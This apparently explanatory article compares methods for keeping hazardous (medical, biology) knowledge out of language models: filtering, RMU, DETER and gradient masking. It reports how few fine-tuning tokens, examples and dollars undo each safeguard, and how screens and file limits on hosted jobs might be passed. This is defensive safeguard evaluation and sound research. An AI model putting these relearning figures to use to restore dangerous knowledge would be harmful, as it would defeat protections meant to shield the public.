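Here $\theta_n$ is the model after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning, $\bar\theta$ is the unfiltered model, and $L$ is the loss on the held-out papers. The unfiltered model is not fine-tuned on PubMed, so the fine-tuned model can narrow the gap in loss just by learning how research papers are written.

A safeguard looks stronger than it is if the fine-tuning used to test it is badly set up. So for each model, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the schedule that reached the target in the fewest tokens. Each step processes 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is only two or three steps, and small differences between the lowest figures don't mean much.

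### Pushing the loss up during pretraining

DETER starts with an ordinary filter. A classifier ranks the documents in a collection of educational web pages by how medical they are, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20 percent of the tokens are gone. In a test, the filter removed 99 percent of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

Pretraining then runs on the remaining text. Every 50 steps, the developer interrupts it for one update on the most medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. Without the details of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the two kinds of update are

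$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; B_F).$$

The first update lowers the loss $\ell$ on a batch $B$ of ordinary text. The second raises the loss on a batch $B_F$ of medical text, with a learning rate $c$ times the ordinary rate $\eta$. The multiplier $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. One extra update in 50 adds about 2 percent to the computation. Memory use rises by a third to a half because the optimizer stores separate records of past gradients for the two kinds of update.

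When the two kinds of update shared records instead of keeping separate ones, the model's medical loss at the end of pretraining was much higher, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing records also hurt the model's performance on biology far more.

The timing of the updates also matters. Glarou and Jaggi took a filtered model with 521 million weights and raised its loss on the same documents after pretraining. This model needed at most 6 percent more tokens to catch up than one with filtering alone. When the updates were spread through pretraining, a model of the same size needed 13.5 times as many.

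### Results for the largest models

The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights. The last three columns show how much each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions exceeded the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, to an already filtered model.

| Method | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Compared with filtering | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
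|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

If the loss rises by $x$, the model gives each token of the correct answer $e^{-x}$ times its former probability, on a geometric average. DETER raises the loss by 0.16 on general questions, which leaves 85 percent of that probability, and by 0.59 on biology, which leaves 55 percent. An honest biology customer would notice the drop in biology. But filtering alone already lowers the biology figure to 64 percent, and RMU and token-level filtering both lower it more than DETER does.

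RMU had the highest loss on medical questions but resisted fine-tuning for only about one step longer than filtering. A high loss before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance.

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model. From 113 million weights to about 1 billion, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million, while the number for filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. RMU took 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as filtering at every size. The damage to biology also shrank, from +1.01 to +0.59, although part of that drop may come from the gentler setting of $c$ in the largest model.

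The trend is less impressive relative to the amount of pretraining. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest saw roughly nine times as much text as the smallest. Undoing DETER took about 0.017 percent of the pretraining token count in the smallest model and 0.010 percent in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between pretraining runs.

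Starting the updates later made the medical knowledge harder to restore but did more damage to related knowledge. In the model with 521 million weights, waiting until 60 percent of the way through pretraining raised the advantage over filtering from 13.5 to 16 times, and the loss on biology questions from +0.70 to +1.02. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model needs some training before its handling of medicine is distinct enough to suppress separately, and that larger models may reach this point earlier.

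### Removing words instead of documents

Token-level filtering, which ranked second in the table, comes from Rathi and Radford. A document filter must keep or discard each document whole, although many documents mix subjects. In Rathi and Radford's training data, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore misses medical passages and discards harmless text.

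They tried two ways of removing single tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but never learns to predict them. If $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, training minimizes

$$\sum_t (1 - m_t)\,\big[-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

The other version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never reaches the model. This leaves gaps in the text, but the model learns less medical knowledge.

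Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the marks to neighboring tokens with weaker activations. They used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the whole collection with little compute.

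They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, $C_f / C_b$, where $C_f$ is the compute used to train a filtered model and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse on biology. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

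Token removal also made refusal training work better. After the same training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A provider that wanted to give customers access to only one of two filtered subjects would have trouble training such a model to refuse only the other.

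In their own relearning test on the largest models, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and one and a half times as many after document filtering. Token removal therefore raised the number of tokens needed to almost nine times that for document filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. The studies used different optimizers, classifiers and model sizes, and it is unclear which of these accounts for the difference.

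The filtering also has to start early in pretraining. In models of up to 521 million weights, starting it 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### Putting the hazardous text in removable weights

Token filters depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but the model then learned everything else less well.

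Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, take a different approach, selective gradient masking. The developer trains on the labeled hazardous text too, but lets it change only a reserved part of the weights. With the weights divided into a reserved part $\theta_f$ and the rest $\theta_r$, a batch $B_F$ of hazardous text leads to the update

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\,\ell(\theta; B_F), \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r .$$

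After training, the developer removes $\theta_f$ and, ideally, the hazardous knowledge with it.

The attraction of selective gradient masking is that it can mostly confine the effect of hazardous text that the labels miss, whereas a filter lets such text train the whole model. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled hazardous examples mostly changed the reserved weights, though nothing restricted their updates to them. Once those weights have specialized in a subject, further text on it seems to be learned there too.

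They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared the method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off than either filter between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi describe the method as robust to adversarial fine-tuning but left it out of their own comparison, so there is no token count to compare with the four in the table.

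Later work on the same principle keeps the reserved weights instead of deleting them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge into modules that a provider can switch on or off depending on how far it trusts the user. This would suit a hosted service, which could give an approved vaccine laboratory the biology module and fine-tune everyone else's models without it. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it has not tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model. It also says the evaluations measured next-token prediction rather than real tasks, and warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

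### Why 0.10 million and 305 million can both be right

Document filtering stopped working after 0.10 million tokens in one study and was still at least partly effective after 305 million in the other. These token counts differ by a factor of about 3,000, and the experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss on unseen medical papers | Accuracy on test questions |
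| Largest model | 1.03 billion weights | 6.9 billion weights |
| Pretraining | About 21 billion tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| Subject | Medicine | Biology close to weapons research |
| Fine-tuning text | General PubMed papers | Papers behind the test questions |
| Learning rate | Best of a search for each model | 0.00002 for every model |

The best-supported explanation is the choice of measure. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 1 billion weights had a PubMed loss only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it had only a small gap to close. But its loss on the answers to medical questions was 1.27 higher. Glarou and Jaggi also tested three smaller filtered models on medical questions when the models reached the PubMed target. None had improved, and in the largest, with 521 million weights, the gap had grown from 1.37 to 1.54.

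So after training on about 0.1 million tokens, these models predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but they didn't answer medical questions as well. They had relearned nothing yet by a measure closer to the one in *Deep Ignorance*. This removes the contradiction, but some uncertainty remains because Glarou and Jaggi don't report how many tokens it would take to close the gap on questions.

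The learning rate could also explain part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi's search settled on 0.001 for the filtered model with 1 billion weights, 50 times the rate in *Deep Ignorance*. The rates aren't directly comparable, because larger models usually need lower ones and the right value depends on the optimizer. O'Brien and colleagues say they did their best to make their fine-tuning strong, but they expect other kinds of tampering would bring back more knowledge. They also averaged two runs that changed all the weights with two that trained only adapters. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which better-chosen settings greatly reduced the reported durability of safeguards. We won't know whether the same would happen to the *Deep Ignorance* models until someone repeats the search on them, which is possible because the models are public.

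Model size is a weaker explanation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. The amount of pretraining may still matter, since the *Deep Ignorance* models trained on about 26 times as much text. As a share of pretraining, 0.10 million tokens is about 0.0005 percent and 305 million is about 0.055 percent. On that measure, the gap shrinks from a factor of 3,000 to a little over 100, but neither study shows that this is the right way to scale the figures.

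The choice of subject may also matter. Medicine is broad and its vocabulary is common on the web, so a filtered model probably keeps a good deal to build on. The biology questions ask for specialized facts that a model may have to learn one by one. This explanation fits Donoway and colleagues' argument that learning many separate concepts takes many examples, but neither study tested it. However, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the same papers their questions were based on, which should have made relearning faster than fine-tuning on general papers.

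The two figures therefore measure different things. A provider shouldn't treat 0.10 million as the number of tokens needed to restore dangerous knowledge, or 305 million as a number that is safe to allow.

### What the figures mean for a hosted job

For a hosted service it is more useful to count examples than tokens. If an example has 500 tokens and the job goes through the file $E$ times, training on $T$ tokens requires

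$$n = \frac{T}{500\,E}$$

examples. Training prices differ between providers and models, so the table assumes a round $25 per million tokens. It also assumes a single pass through the file.

| Result | Training tokens | Examples | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering matched on medical loss | 0.10 million | 200 | $2.50 |
| RMU matched | 0.15 million | 300 | $3.75 |
| Token-level filtering matched | 0.23 million | 460 | $5.75 |
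| DETER matched | 2.09 million | 4,180 | $52 |
| *Deep Ignorance* filter, not matched on questions | 305 million | 610,000 | $7,625 |

*Deep Ignorance* trained on the papers twice, so the file would hold about 305,000 examples, or some 600 megabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. DETER's 4,180 examples would take up about 8 megabytes. A limit on file size could stop the larger job, but one low enough to stop the smaller job would also shut out honest customers with a few thousand examples. The provider would also have to add up the tokens from all of a customer's jobs, since a customer can train the same model again.

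Cost would not prevent relearning in any of the first four rows. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 per job in their audit experiment. At the assumed price, that would buy 4.8 million tokens, more than twice as many as it took to undo DETER.

DETER's larger figure is more useful to a provider that screens the file. In a file of 10,000 examples, 200 on the hazardous subject make up 2 percent, and a screen that tolerates some flagged examples might accept that. It is much harder to overlook 42 percent. But Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only on medical text, so they don't show whether a company's papers on a neighboring subject would undo the suppression by accident, as ten general biology texts did with RMU.

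A hosted service would also change the number of tokens needed, because the provider can restrict the optimizer and learning rate, which Glarou and Jaggi were free to choose. Among their smallest filtered models, the one pretrained and fine-tuned with a more common optimizer needed 0.27 million tokens to catch up instead of 0.13 million. Restricting the settings might therefore double the tokens needed, though slower training would also cost honest customers more.

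None of these counts carries over to a frontier model. Glarou and Jaggi say their experiments don't establish whether the trend continues in larger models or holds for truly hazardous subjects. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective up to a certain model size and less effective beyond it, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. A provider would have to run the relearning test on its own model, under the training settings it offers customers, and score it with questions as well as loss.
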